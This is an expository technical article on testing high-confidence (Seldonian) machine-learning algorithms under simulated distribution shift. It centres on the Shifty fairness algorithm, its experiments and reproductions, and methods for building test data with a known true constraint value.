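# Testing safe machine-learning algorithms under simulated distribution shift: design, reporting and limits

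## What a safe learning algorithm promises and how a shift can break the promise

Machine-learning algorithms use data to produce a model, a rule that predicts a student's grades, sorts loan applications or calculates an insulin dose. Most search for the model that does best on one objective, such as accuracy. High-confidence, or Seldonian, algorithms add a limit on unwanted behaviour. The user sets the limit (for instance, that a grade predictor may not favour men over women by more than 0.05 grade points), and the designer proves that the algorithm will rarely return a model that breaks it.

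The proof behind a safety guarantee usually assumes that the cases a model meets in use come from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, distributions shift because populations change, and so do the relationships between a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. To test a guarantee under distribution shift, researchers simulate the shift. They generate or resample data with known properties, alter the data in a controlled way, run the algorithm many times, and count how often it returns an unsafe model.

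The word "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, whose predictions hold only as probabilities. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) uses probabilistic guarantees because nobody can, in general, guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, presents the full framework. It criticises standard practice for leaving safety to the user, who has to add a penalty to the objective and guess its weight. The framework makes safety the designer's responsibility instead.

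### The promise, term by term

For a single constraint the promise reads:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is a complete training data set. The algorithm a maps each data set to a model, so a(D) is the model it returns when trained on D. The constraint function g gives each model a number for its unwanted behaviour, and values above zero count as unsafe. The allowed failure probability, δ, is the largest probability with which the algorithm may return an unsafe model, and 1 − δ is the confidence level.

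Only the data set D is random. Any particular model has one value of g, above zero or not, so the 95% probability applies to the procedure that produced the model and not to the model itself. Thomas and colleagues explain that if someone drew a great many complete data sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most roughly 100δ per cent of the resulting models would be unsafe. A single model therefore cannot confirm or refute the promise. With δ = 0.05, for example, the promise allows about one failure in twenty runs. A test needs many trials, each with a new draw of training data, a new run of the algorithm and a check of whether the resulting model is safe.

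The definition of g may include a second probability, separate from δ. For example, a hospital might call a tumour classifier safe if it misses at most 0.1% of malignant tumours. That 0.1% is a rate among patients, whereas δ is a rate among training data sets. Anyone who confuses the two will misinterpret a test result.

The constraint has to apply to the output of the whole procedure, including the search for a model. Thomas and colleagues rejected the alternative of letting the algorithm pick any model that the data support with confidence 1 − δ. An algorithm that searches many models will find some that look safe by luck, and the probability of ending up with an unsafe one can be as high as δ times the number of models. With δ = 0.05 and twenty models, that upper limit is 1.

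### How an algorithm can keep it

The usual design splits the data between candidate selection and a safety test. In the regression algorithms of Thomas and colleagues, 20% of the records go to candidate selection, which looks for the model that does best on the main objective among those likely to pass the safety test. This step uses a deliberately widened margin, because a candidate that narrowly passes on the first portion of the data often fails on the second. The other 80% go to the safety test. Each held-out record, or pair of records where g compares two groups, yields an unbiased estimate of g for the candidate. The test averages these estimates and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper confidence bound, U. If U is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

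Returning No Solution Found counts as safe. This is reasonable when an existing practice can continue, such as using the insulin doses a physician has already set, but Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit problems where a new decision must be made even if no solution is found. It also means that an algorithm that never returns a model never breaks the promise. Researchers therefore report the solution rate, the share of trials in which the algorithm returns a model, alongside the failure rate.

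*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof for language models, where g is the average harmfulness of a model's responses, as rated by a learned scoring model, minus a tolerance. An unsafe model gets through only if g is above zero and U is at or below zero, which means that U is below the true g. Because U is a valid upper bound at level 1 − δ, this happens with probability at most δ. The argument holds however the candidate is selected, provided that selection never uses the held-out data, so a poor selection step may make the algorithm return fewer solutions but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

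The guarantee applies to the failure rate over all trials, including those that end in No Solution Found. An algorithm with δ = 0.05 that returns a model in only 4% of trials could therefore meet the guarantee even if every model it returned were unsafe.

The required margin depends on what the designer is willing to assume. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of estimates that stay within an interval of known width b. With m independent held-out estimates, its margin is b√(ln(1/δ)/2m). Student's t-test uses the estimates' sample standard deviation s instead, and its margin is s·t/√m, where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The t-test is exact only if the average of the estimates is normally distributed, which for real data is an approximation that improves as m grows. For 1,000 estimates with a possible range of 1 and a standard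 deviation of 0.2, Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 is about 0.039 and the t-test's is about 0.010. A candidate with a sample average of −0.02 would therefore pass the t-test but fail a test based on Hoeffding's inequality.

Thomas and colleagues reserve the word Seldonian for algorithms whose bounds hold without such approximations and call the others quasi-Seldonian. Seldonian algorithms can need far more data. On synthetic records of job applicants, with δ = 0.05, their Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000. Both kept their failure rate under δ. The Hoeffding version never returned an unsafe model, a sign of how conservative its bound is.

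They also warn against calling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by listing its approximation as an assumption. Chittepu and colleagues come close to this, since their main theorem assumes normally distributed estimates, though they offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative when the estimates have known bounds. The distinction matters for test design because a failure rate above δ on unshifted data points to a mistake in an exact algorithm's proof or code, while in a quasi-Seldonian algorithm it may only mean that the normal approximation was poor at that sample size.

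### The experiments that set the format

The *Science* paper used records of 43,303 students in Brazil, with scores on nine entrance exams and grade-point averages (GPAs) for the first three semesters at university. The first experiment was to predict GPA, with g limiting the gap between the average prediction errors for men and for women to 0.05. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all favoured men, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28. The quasi-Seldonian versions had gaps of 0.03 or less. Adding a light penalty to ordinary regression gave a gap of 0.26, and a penalty ten times heavier gave 0.04. The framework is meant to spare users from guessing how heavy such a penalty should be.

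This experiment is a weak test of the promise, though. Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's GPA after training on all the others, so any two of the 43,303 training sets share all but one of their students. Training sets this similar provide little evidence of how the algorithm behaves across fresh data sets.

Their classification experiment is much closer to what the promise describes. They predicted whether a student's GPA would reach 3.0, applying five definitions of fairness in turn, including demographic parity (similar rates of favourable predictions for men and women). They ran 250 trials for each size of training set. In each trial, they drew a training set at random, ran the algorithms, and tested the returned models on a larger set drawn from the remaining students. They plotted accuracy, solution rate and failure rate against the amount of training data, with a dashed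 line marking δ = 0.05 on the failure-rate plot. The failure rates of the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers stayed below that line throughout. Two well-known fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, often returned unfair models from small training sets, even under definitions they were built for. However, the Seldonian methods sometimes had low accuracy and returned few solutions until there was plenty of training data.

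A further experiment simulated insulin dosing. The simulator models the metabolism of a person with type 1 diabetes, and the US Food and Drug Administration accepts it in place of animal trials for pre-clinical testing. One simulated adult ate three meals a day of random size at random times. Each model was a way of setting the rule for insulin before meals, and it was unsafe if it made low blood sugar more prevalent than under the initial treatment. This algorithm chose from a short fixed list of candidates, without splitting its data, and tightened every test to account for the number of candidates. Over 200 trials it never returned an unsafe change, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm without the safety constraint often made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though its objective penalised that.

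The three curves have since become the standard format for testing Seldonian algorithms. In these first experiments, however, the test data came from the same source as the training data. The test students were those left over from the pool used for training, and the simulated adult kept the same metabolism and eating pattern.

### A promise about the average is a different promise

Much other work on statistical guarantees for machine learning belongs to conformal prediction, which turns a single prediction into a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with at least a stated probability. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) explains that this probability is an average over the calibration data, the new input and its outcome. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the idea from sets that miss the right answer to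 other kinds of loss, and bounds the expected loss by a chosen level α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version of this result in which the expectation is also an average over both the calibration data and the test case.

An average guarantee doesn't imply a high-probability guarantee, or vice versa. Suppose an algorithm's models have an error rate of 5% on half of all data sets and 15% on the other half. The average is 10%, which satisfies an average guarantee at that level. But if a model is unsafe when g = error rate − 0.10 is positive, the algorithm returns an unsafe model half the time. Now suppose the error rate is exactly 10% on 95 data sets in a hundred and 100% on the other five. This algorithm satisfies the high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.05, yet its average error is 14.5%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026)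 similarly describes high-probability bounds as more conservative but protective against the worst outcomes, and average bounds as tighter but permitting occasional violations.

Some conformal methods offer both an average guarantee and a high-probability one. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reports a bound by Vovk for split conformal prediction, which calibrates on held-out data. Under this bound, a data set is very unlikely to produce an error rate much higher than the stated one. Such results resemble the Seldonian guarantee because they have two parameters, one for the error rate and one for the chance of an unlucky data set. A test has to match the kind of guarantee. The mean loss over trials is the right summary for a conformal average, but it does not test a Seldonian guarantee, which requires the share of trials that end with g above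 zero.

### Four kinds of shift

The training data come from the training distribution, and the cases the model is used on come from the deployment distribution. The two distributions can differ in several ways. Below, x stands for the inputs, y for the outcome and t for a person's group.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | In grade prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | How common different inputs are, p(x) | The link from inputs to outcomes, p(y given x) | More applicants have low exam scores, but a given score still goes with the same grades |
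| Outcome | The link from inputs to outcomes, p(y given x) | Often p(x), though it may change too | Professors mark more strictly, so the same scores lead to lower grades |
| Label | How common different outcomes are, p(y) | The inputs that go with each outcome, p(x given y) | More students reach a GPA of 3.0, but those who do have the same spread of scores as before |
| Demographic | The proportions of groups, p(t) | Everything inside each group, p(x, y given t) | More women apply, with the same scores and grades among women as before |

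These kinds of shift can overlap. If group membership is not among the model's inputs, a demographic shift can look like an outcome shift. For example, if students with a given exam score now come from a different mix of groups, their average grade can change even though no group's average at that score has changed. A label shift generally changes p(y given x) too. Deploying a model can also cause a shift, as when loan applicants change their behaviour to suit a lender's model.

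### Safe before the shift, unsafe after it

For example, a model might predict whether students will reach a GPA of 3.0 and err on 5% of students in group A and 20% in group B. The user allows an overall error rate of 10%, so g is the error rate minus 0.10.

In the training distribution, 80% of students belong to group A. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, so g = −0.02 and the model is safe. In deployment, the groups are the same size, so the error rate rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. Now g = +0.025 and the same model is unsafe, although the error rate within each group has not changed. The model becomes unsafe once group B makes up more than a third of the population.

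The safety test gives no protection here. Suppose candidate selection chooses this model, or one with the same error rates, whatever the training data. With 10,000 held-out students and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.012, which puts the upper bound on g at around −0.008. The model passes in more than 99 of every 100 trials. The failure rate is zero on the training distribution but above 99% on the deployment distribution, even though the algorithm is exact and guaranteed a rate of at most 5%. More training data would push the deployment failure rate closer to 100%, because a larger sample reduces uncertainty only about the training distribution.

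Whether a shift matters also depends on g. If the user had limited the gap between the two groups' error rates, that gap would have been 15 percentage points both before and after the shift, because changing a group's size does not change the error rate within it. Similarly, a change in the share of women alone does not affect whether a model meets a limit on the gap between men and women, but a change in where the men and women come from can, if the model does better in some regions than in others.

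The proof's weak point is its reliance on unbiased estimates. The held-out estimates are unbiased for g on the distribution that supplied them, Thomas and colleagues define g through averages over that same distribution, and U is an upper bound on that g. The user cares about g on the deployment distribution, and no step of the proof connects the two. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes an unchanging distribution of prompts and can degrade if, for example, harmful prompts that were rare in training become common. Safety failures under shift have also been observed in simulation. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) found that treatment policies that met their safety constraints in training frequently violated them on unseen patients in a diabetes simulator, although the methods they tested were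 not Seldonian.

To cover deployment, a method needs a declared shift set Q, the set of distributions it is prepared for, and must keep the failure probability at or below δ for every distribution in Q. Shifty, a Seldonian algorithm for demographic shift, does this for a stated range of group proportions. In the example, if Q includes shares of group B from 20% to 50%, the safety test has to bound the error rate for a 50% share, where the rate is highest. With enough data, the test would almost always reject the model.

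Q must exclude some outcome shifts for the guarantee to be useful. If it includes every possible outcome shift, it includes one where every student has a 50% chance of reaching a GPA of 3.0, regardless of their features. Every model would then be wrong half the time, so an algorithm could keep to a 10% error limit only by returning No Solution Found in at least 1 − δ of its trials.

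## A complete example: testing a fairness guarantee when group proportions change

Shifty adapts the Seldonian safety test to deployments where group proportions have changed. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* as the first algorithm to give high-confidence fairness guarantees in that situation without any data from deployment. The user supplies the training data, the constraint, δ and a description of the shift, which gives either the exact new group proportions or a range for each group's proportion.

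### Which group shifts and which group fairness protects

Shifty distinguishes the fairness attribute, S, which defines the groups that the model must treat alike, from the demographic attribute, T, which defines the groups whose proportions change. One experiment uses race as S and sex as T to test whether a model that treats two races alike will still do so when the share of women changes.

A fairness guarantee may not hold when group proportions change. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 40% of white men, 20% of black men and 10% of women of either race, and that the share of women is the same in both races. If half the population is female, the model predicts a high income for 25% of white people and 15% of black people, a gap of 10 percentage points. If only a fifth is female, but the model and the make-up of each of the four groups stay the same, the rates are 34% and 18%, and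 the gap grows to 16 points.

The guarantee assumes that everything inside each group defined by T stays the same, including its mix of inputs, outcomes and fairness groups. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) credits the term "demographic shift" to Giguere and colleagues but defines it differently, as a change in the proportions of the sensitive groups themselves. As in the grade example, such a shift cannot change whether a model meets a limit on the gap between those groups, so testing that limit is informative only if the shifting attribute is a different one.

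### Estimating the deployment rate from training data

Shifty follows the usual Seldonian design, with the data split evenly between candidate selection and the safety test. The safety test is new in that it estimates g on the deployment distribution.

The simplest constraints limit a single average:

g(θ) = E[H | ξ] − τ

Here θ is the model, H is a measurement on each case, ξ is a condition that picks out the relevant cases, and τ is the tolerance. If the goal is to keep the false-positive rate for women below 20%, H is 1 when the model predicts a positive outcome and 0 otherwise, ξ selects women whose true outcome is negative, and τ is 0.2. A prime marks the same quantity in deployment. The algorithm must find an upper bound on E[H′ | ξ′] without any deployment data.

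Shifty replaces H with a reweighted variable, Ĥ = ϕ(T)H. The importance weight ϕ(t) is the share of group t among the relevant cases in deployment, divided by its share among them in training:

ϕ(t) = Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) / Pr(T = t | ξ)

The proof that Ĥ has the right mean is short:

1. The deployment average is a weighted sum of group averages: E[H′ | ξ′] = Σ E[H′ | ξ′, T′ = t] · Pr(T′ = t | ξ′), summing over the groups t.
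2. Nothing changes inside a group, so each deployment group average E[H′ | ξ′, T′ = t] equals the training one, E[H | ξ, T = t].
3. By the definition of ϕ, each deployment share Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) equals ϕ(t) · Pr(T = t | ξ).
4. Substituting both gives Σ E[H | ξ, T = t] · ϕ(t) · Pr(T = t | ξ), which is E[ϕ(T)H | ξ], an average over the training distribution.

The second step uses the demographic-shift assumption, and the argument fails without it. The third requires every group that appears in deployment to have a probability above zero in training. (The theorem as published asks only for a probability of at least zero, which is always true and so must be a slip.)

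The grade predictor from the previous section errs on 5% of students in group A and 20% in group B. Group B grows from 20% of students in training to 50% in deployment. The constraint covers all students, so ξ excludes nobody. Dividing each group's deployment share by its training share gives a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for group A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for group B. On training data, the mean of Ĥ is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.125, which equals the deployment error rate of 12.5%.

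When ξ excludes some cases, the new population shares are not enough to set the weights. Suppose a constraint concerns only women and the shift is between regions. In training, half the population lives in the north and half in the south, and women make up 40% of northerners and 60% of southerners. In deployment, 80% of the population lives in the north. Dividing the new regional shares by the old ones gives weights of 1.6 and 0.4. But the share of women who live in the north rises from 40% to about 73%, so the correct weights are about 1.82 and 0.45. The simpler weights would understate every rate among women by 12%. Shifty therefore combines the new group shares, which the user supplies, with two quantities from the training data: how often ξ holds in each group, and how the groups are distributed among the cases where it holds.

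### From an estimate to a guarantee

Giguere and colleagues build their main version, Shifty-ttest, on Student's t-test. With N relevant held-out cases, the upper bound is

Û = mean of Ĥ + t · ŝ/√N

where ŝ is the sample standard deviation of Ĥ and t is the same quantile as in the ordinary t-test. Shifty returns the candidate if Û − τ is at or below zero.

In the grade example, with 10,000 held-out students and δ = 0.05, Û is about 0.133. This exceeds the tolerance of 0.10, so Shifty rejects the model that the ordinary test passed in more than 99 trials out of 100. But reweighting also raises the standard deviation from 0.27 to 0.50, because a few students now carry much of the weight. Shifty would therefore need about 3.4 times as many held-out students to get the same margin as the ordinary test.

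Often the user knows the future proportions only roughly. Q then contains every mix of groups that fits within the stated intervals, and Shifty uses the largest value of Û that any mix in Q produces. The guarantee still holds because, whichever mix in Q is the true one, the bound computed for that mix holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the maximum over Q is at least as large. Searching over mixes therefore doesn't need the kind of correction that searching over models does. A tester can even pick the worst mix for each candidate after seeing the candidate, because that choice depends on the candidate and the population, not on the held-out sample.

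Fairness constraints usually compare two or more rates, and a single record cannot provide an estimate of a quantity such as the ratio between two groups' rates. Shifty builds a confidence interval for each rate, dividing δ among the intervals so that all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. It then calculates the largest value g could take if every rate lay within its interval. For example, if the intervals for two groups' rates are 0.29 to 0.31 and 0.26 to 0.28, the gap could be as large as 0.05. The method ignores any relationship between the rates, which makes the bound looser than necessary. The looser bound is safe, but it means Shifty returns fewer models.

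Candidate selection minimises an estimate of classification error plus a penalty for models that look unfair somewhere in Q. The text describes the error term as the worst case over Q, but the formula takes the smallest value. The guarantee is unaffected whichever the code uses, but accuracy and the solution rate could suffer.

### The experiments

Giguere and colleagues used two datasets. The first was the Adult census data, which contains records of 48,842 people from 1994. They kept only the records of black and white people, and the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Race was the fairness attribute and sex was the demographic attribute. The second dataset was the Brazilian student records from the *Science* paper, again with a GPA threshold of 3.0. For this dataset, sex was the fairness attribute and the mix of races shifted.

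They ran separate experiments for five definitions of fairness:

| Definition | What it limits | Limit, Adult | Limit, Brazilian students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Gap in rates of positive predictions | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Disparate impact | Lower rate of positive predictions divided by the higher | At least 0.8 | At least 0.8 |
| Equal opportunity | Gap in false-positive rates | 0.15 | 0.05 |
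| Equalized odds | Gap in false-positive rates plus gap in false-negative rates | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Predictive equality | Gap in false-negative rates | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The table follows the published formulas. Most other work uses "equal opportunity" to mean comparing true-positive rates, which is equivalent to what the table lists under "predictive equality", so definitions need to be checked before comparing results under these two names with other work.

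The researchers set δ = 0.05 and ran 25 trials for each training-set size. That is few for measuring a 5% failure rate, since one failure in 25 is already 4%. In each trial, they drew a training set at random from the full dataset, ran every algorithm on it, and calculated the true g of each returned model by reweighting the full dataset to the deployment mix. Under a known shift, Shifty received the exact new proportions. On Adult, for example, one sex fell from 32% of the population to 15%. Under an unknown shift, Shifty received only intervals, and the researchers evaluated each model on the mix within those intervals that made it least fair.

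The comparison algorithms were an ordinary Seldonian algorithm, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints, and RFLearn, which is designed for covariate shift but has no guarantee. None of them has a guarantee that covers this kind of shift, so their failures don't refute one. The ordinary Seldonian algorithm is useful as a control. If its failure rate had stayed below δ after the shift, the shift would have been too mild to test Shifty's guarantee.

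### What they found

Shifty's failure rate in deployment never rose above 0.05 on either dataset under any of the five definitions. The ordinary Seldonian algorithm and most of the others often failed after the shift. However, Fairlearn was consistently fair on Adult under the equal-opportunity constraint. On the Brazilian data, Fairlearn and RFLearn had failure rates close to 0.05, and frequently above it, under the other four definitions.

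On Adult, Shifty's accuracy was close to that of the best comparison algorithm. Once it had enough data, Shifty also returned a model in most experiments, but not for Brazilian students under equal opportunity, equalized odds or predictive equality. In those three cases it tended to return No Solution Found, while every comparison algorithm returned unfair models more than 5% of the time. This shows that Shifty can avoid returning a bad model, but it provides little evidence about whether the models it does return are safe, because it returned so few.

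Giguere and colleagues attribute the missing solutions to strict constraints, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the limit for predictive equality was twice as strict on Adult, where Shifty usually found a solution. The small size of one racial group in the Brazilian data probably matters too. The known shift raised that group from 0.6% of students to 30%, so each of its members counted roughly fifty times. A held-out sample of 5,000 students would contain about 30 people from the group, and fewer in each category once a constraint separated them by sex and outcome, so estimates that depend on them need wide margins.

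### Which faults such a test can find

Giguere and colleagues made every simulated deployment satisfy Shifty's assumptions, so that too many failures would indicate a problem with the algorithm rather than a wrong description of the shift. Testing is still useful when the guarantee has been proved, because the program that runs differs from the algorithm in the proof.

One difference is the t-test's normal approximation. A classifier's errors are zeros and ones, and after reweighting they can be very uneven. The Brazilian data include a group with 0.2% of the students, and the intervals allow its share to grow to 30%, giving each member a weight of about 150. Suppose a model errs on 40% of that group and 5% of everyone else. With the group at 30%, the error rate is 15.5%, above a limit of 10%. But a held-out sample of 1,000 students will contain, on average, fewer than one error from that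 group, and about 45% of such samples will contain none. In those samples, the estimated error rate is about 3.5%, the standard deviation is also small, and the model passes. An algorithm that kept choosing this model would have a failure rate of about 45%, even though δ is set at 0.05. Trials with small samples and a rare group can reveal this fault. Giguere and colleagues advise against relying on the t-test version when there are very few training observations.

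The proof also assumes that the training proportions used in the weights are known. The program estimates them from data, which can make the margin too narrow or too wide. It also uses a numerical optimiser to find the largest bound over Q. If the optimiser stops short of the maximum, a model that is unsafe under group proportions the optimiser missed can pass. Ordinary coding mistakes could have the same effect.

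The published test could miss a fault in the optimiser because the evaluation used the same optimisation method as the algorithm to find each model's worst mix. If both searches miss a mix on which the model is unfair, the trial records the model as safe. Using a different search method in the evaluation would avoid this. With two groups, trying a fine grid of values for one group's share is enough.

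Trials inside Q cannot show whether the real deployment will be inside Q, however many are run. Giguere and colleagues warn that the guarantee may fail if the user picks the wrong demographic attribute, if the range is wrong, or if the people within a group change. For illustration, they used a formula to produce the intervals in their own experiments, but they expect real users to set them from knowledge of the application.

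### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Two teams repeated the study for *ReScience C*, a journal devoted to reproducing computational research. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original experiments in about 80 hours of computing, using the published code with small adjustments, and report results close to the original ones. An exact comparison was difficult because the original study gave its results only in graphs. The team released its own raw numbers.

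Buchner and colleagues found support for the fairness guarantee under both known and unknown shifts, but could not verify that Shifty loses no accuracy. They note that Shifty and the comparison algorithms used different classifiers and optimisation methods, so a difference in accuracy could come from the algorithm, the classifier or the optimisation method. Some settings in the code differed from those in the paper. The team also questioned the claim that Shifty works with any type of model. They accept it in theory, but the code can train candidates only with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that needs more time, computing power and data than the usual gradient-based training.

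The second reproduction, by Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, added a dataset on diabetes and a small neural network as a second classifier. According to the accompanying code repository, Shifty never returned an unfair model, including in the new experiments. Its accuracy was about 3% below that of the other fairness methods. The team did not find enough evidence that Shifty avoids returning No Solution Found when it has more training data.

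The two teams appear to disagree about accuracy because they tested different claims. Giguere and colleagues write in their introduction that Shifty's models show no loss of accuracy given sufficient data, and in an appendix that the loss was very small. Buchner and colleagues tested the first statement and could not confirm it. Agafonov and colleagues tested for a minor loss and counted a 3% loss as strong support, so a loss of around 3% would be consistent with both verdicts.

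The doubt about No Solution Found is more serious. The original study reported few problems finding solutions under demographic parity and disparate impact, the two definitions the repository covers. If the solution rate does not rise with more data, the constraint may be impossible to satisfy across Q, the training sets may still be too small, or candidate selection may be producing poor candidates. Any of these would limit the algorithm's usefulness without making the guarantee false.

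Both teams' findings give the guarantee some support, particularly Agafonov and colleagues' tests with new data and a new classifier. Rerunning the original code provides weaker evidence, because any mistake in how that code evaluates a model would recur in the reproduction. Buchner and colleagues found the code complex and sparsely documented, and said it was hard to verify that each part worked as expected.

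### What later work has added

Later studies have mostly used Shifty as a baseline or addressed related problems. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, also study high-probability guarantees, but for changes in the inputs and using a separate calibration set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, propose a simplified Shifty without the upper confidence bound and do not compare its failure rate with any δ, so their results are not evidence for a guarantee. Prinster and colleagues point out that the Seldonian approach in general can certify a model that its own algorithm returns, but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained.

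*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compares Shifty with a method that changes the training data before fitting a model. Shifty was given the exact test distribution, which is a generous condition. It produced fairer models than the baseline, but the new method's models were fairer still, with similar or higher accuracy. The paper attributes this to Shifty choosing among models already trained on the original data, while the new method trained a model on corrected data. The comparison reports how unfair the models were on average, but not how often each method exceeded a stated limit, which is what Shifty's guarantee covers.

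*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) is the closest recent successor. In its framework, the groups whose proportions change are the protected groups themselves, so the gap between them stays the same, but the overall rate of positive predictions changes as one group grows. The proposed method, STABLE, combines models trained on differently weighted data. It aims to keep the gap small and the overall rate close to a chosen target, whatever the mix of groups, and comes with a high-probability bound on how far the rate can deviate from that target.

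They also tried a real change of population, training on census data from California and testing on 11 other states with different racial compositions. With a limit of 0.01 on the gap in positive predictions, Shifty had an accuracy of 0.651, compared with 0.751 for an unconstrained model and 0.764 for STABLE. Shifty was also by far the furthest from the target rate, at a distance of 0.403, but it was not designed to track that target. It was the only method whose average gap stayed within the limit, at 0.006, compared with 0.052 for STABLE. The accuracy figures therefore compare models with very different levels of fairness. Shifty's models may have given nearly everyone the same prediction, which would keep the gap small but greatly reduce accuracy.

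Computing time affects how thoroughly anyone can test the guarantee. On the Adult data, a typical Shifty run that returned a model took Taturyan and colleagues about three minutes on an Apple M2 computer, compared with six seconds for a standard constrained method. At that rate, a thousand Shifty trials at one training-set size would take about two days. They averaged results over ten random seeds each for Adult and COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, and five for the state data. They also discarded the runs in which Shifty returned No Solution Found, which made up half of the runs at some settings. The averages therefore describe only the models that passed Shifty's test. They cannot provide a failure rate over all trials, because the discarded runs count as safe under Shifty's guarantee.

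## Building training and deployment data with a known truth

To count failures, a tester needs the true value of g on the deployment distribution for every model the algorithm returns. Testers rarely know this value in real deployments because they see only a limited sample of outcomes, often after a long delay. In a simulation, the tester controls the source of the data and can calculate g, or estimate it as closely as computing time allows. That source can be a probability distribution the tester writes down, a real dataset treated as the whole population, or a simulator that models how outcomes arise.

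### A written-down distribution

The University of Massachusetts' online tutorial *Simple Problem* uses a small regression task. The input X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome Y is X plus noise with the same distribution. The model predicts Y as θ₁X + θ₂. Its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, must lie between 1.25 and 2.0, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. The lower limit is artificial and puts safety in conflict with accuracy, because the most accurate model has an MSE of 1.

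Anyone who knows the distribution can work out a model's true error with algebra:

MSE = 1 + (θ₁ − 1)² + θ₂²

The two values of g are then MSE − 2.0 and 1.25 − MSE, with no sampling error. To introduce a shift, the tester changes the distribution and updates the formula to match. If X has mean μ and variance σ² in deployment, and Y is still X plus the same noise, the error becomes:

MSE = 1 + (θ₁ − 1)²σ² + ((θ₁ − 1)μ + θ₂)²

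Models that look equally safe in training can differ greatly in safety after a distribution shift. A model with θ₁ = 0.4 and θ₂ = 0 and a model with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.6 both have an MSE of 1.36 on the training distribution. If the mean of X rises from 0 to 2, the first model's MSE rises to 2.80, well over the limit. The second model's MSE stays at 1.36 because its predictions are too high by the same average amount at every value of X. The tester therefore has to calculate g in deployment separately for each returned model.

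*Plotting*, a later page of the UMass tutorial, describes a full experiment on this problem without a shift. It uses twelve training-set sizes, doubling from 32 to 65,536, with 1,000 trials at each. UMass evaluates the models on about 6.5 million newly generated points, 100 times the largest training set, because most problems have no exact formula for the error. This problem does have one, so a tester who adapts the code to a shift can use the formula to check the evaluation step. In the original experiment, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm's failure rate peaked at 0.005, far below the allowed 0.1, and its solution rate levelled off at around 80%.

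Distributions specified by the tester are by far the most common choice in medical statistics. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, reviewed 100 articles with simulations and found that 97 used them, 69 of those without basing any parameter values on real data. The tester can make these distributions as extreme as they like, which helps them find the point where a method fails. But the simulated data contain only the complications the tester thought to include. Real records have skewed values, rare combinations and dependencies between many variables, any of which could make a t-test unreliable even if it works well on data without them.

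### A real dataset treated as the population

The second approach keeps those complications. The tester declares that the rows of a real dataset are the entire population, and draws training sets from them. The true g is then an average over a finite list of rows. For a demographic shift, with inputs x, outcome y, fairness group s and shifting group t, the procedure is:

1. Take all N rows as the population. The training distribution gives each row the same probability, 1/N.
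2. Choose the deployment proportion q_t of each group t, or the range of proportions that makes up the declared shift set. Every group with q_t above zero needs at least one row.
3. Define the deployment distribution as Q(x,y,s,t) = (N[x,y,s,t]/N[t])·q_t, where N[x,y,s,t] is the number of rows with those four values and N[t] is the number of rows in group t.
4. Draw m rows at random, with replacement, as the training set.
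5. Run the algorithm on the training set. Tell it the constraint, δ and whatever a real user would know about the shift, but nothing else about the population.
6. If the algorithm returns No Solution Found, record the trial as safe. Otherwise, apply the model to all N rows and calculate g, giving each row in group t a weight of q_t/N[t]. If the shift set contains many mixes, search for the one with the largest g.
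7. Record a failure if g is above zero, then return to step 4 for the next trial.

The formula in step 3 changes only the group proportions. The fraction N[x,y,s,t]/N[t] describes the make-up of group t and does not involve q_t. The probabilities within the group add up to q_t.

In the grade example, group A has 8,000 students and group B has 2,000, and the model errs on 400 students in each. For a deployment with equal groups, each row in A has a weight of 0.5/8,000 and each row in B has a weight of 0.5/2,000. The weighted errors add up to 12.5%, as before. To calculate a rate within a subset, such as the false positive rate among women, the tester divides the total weight of the women who are false positives by the total weight of the women whose true outcome is negative.

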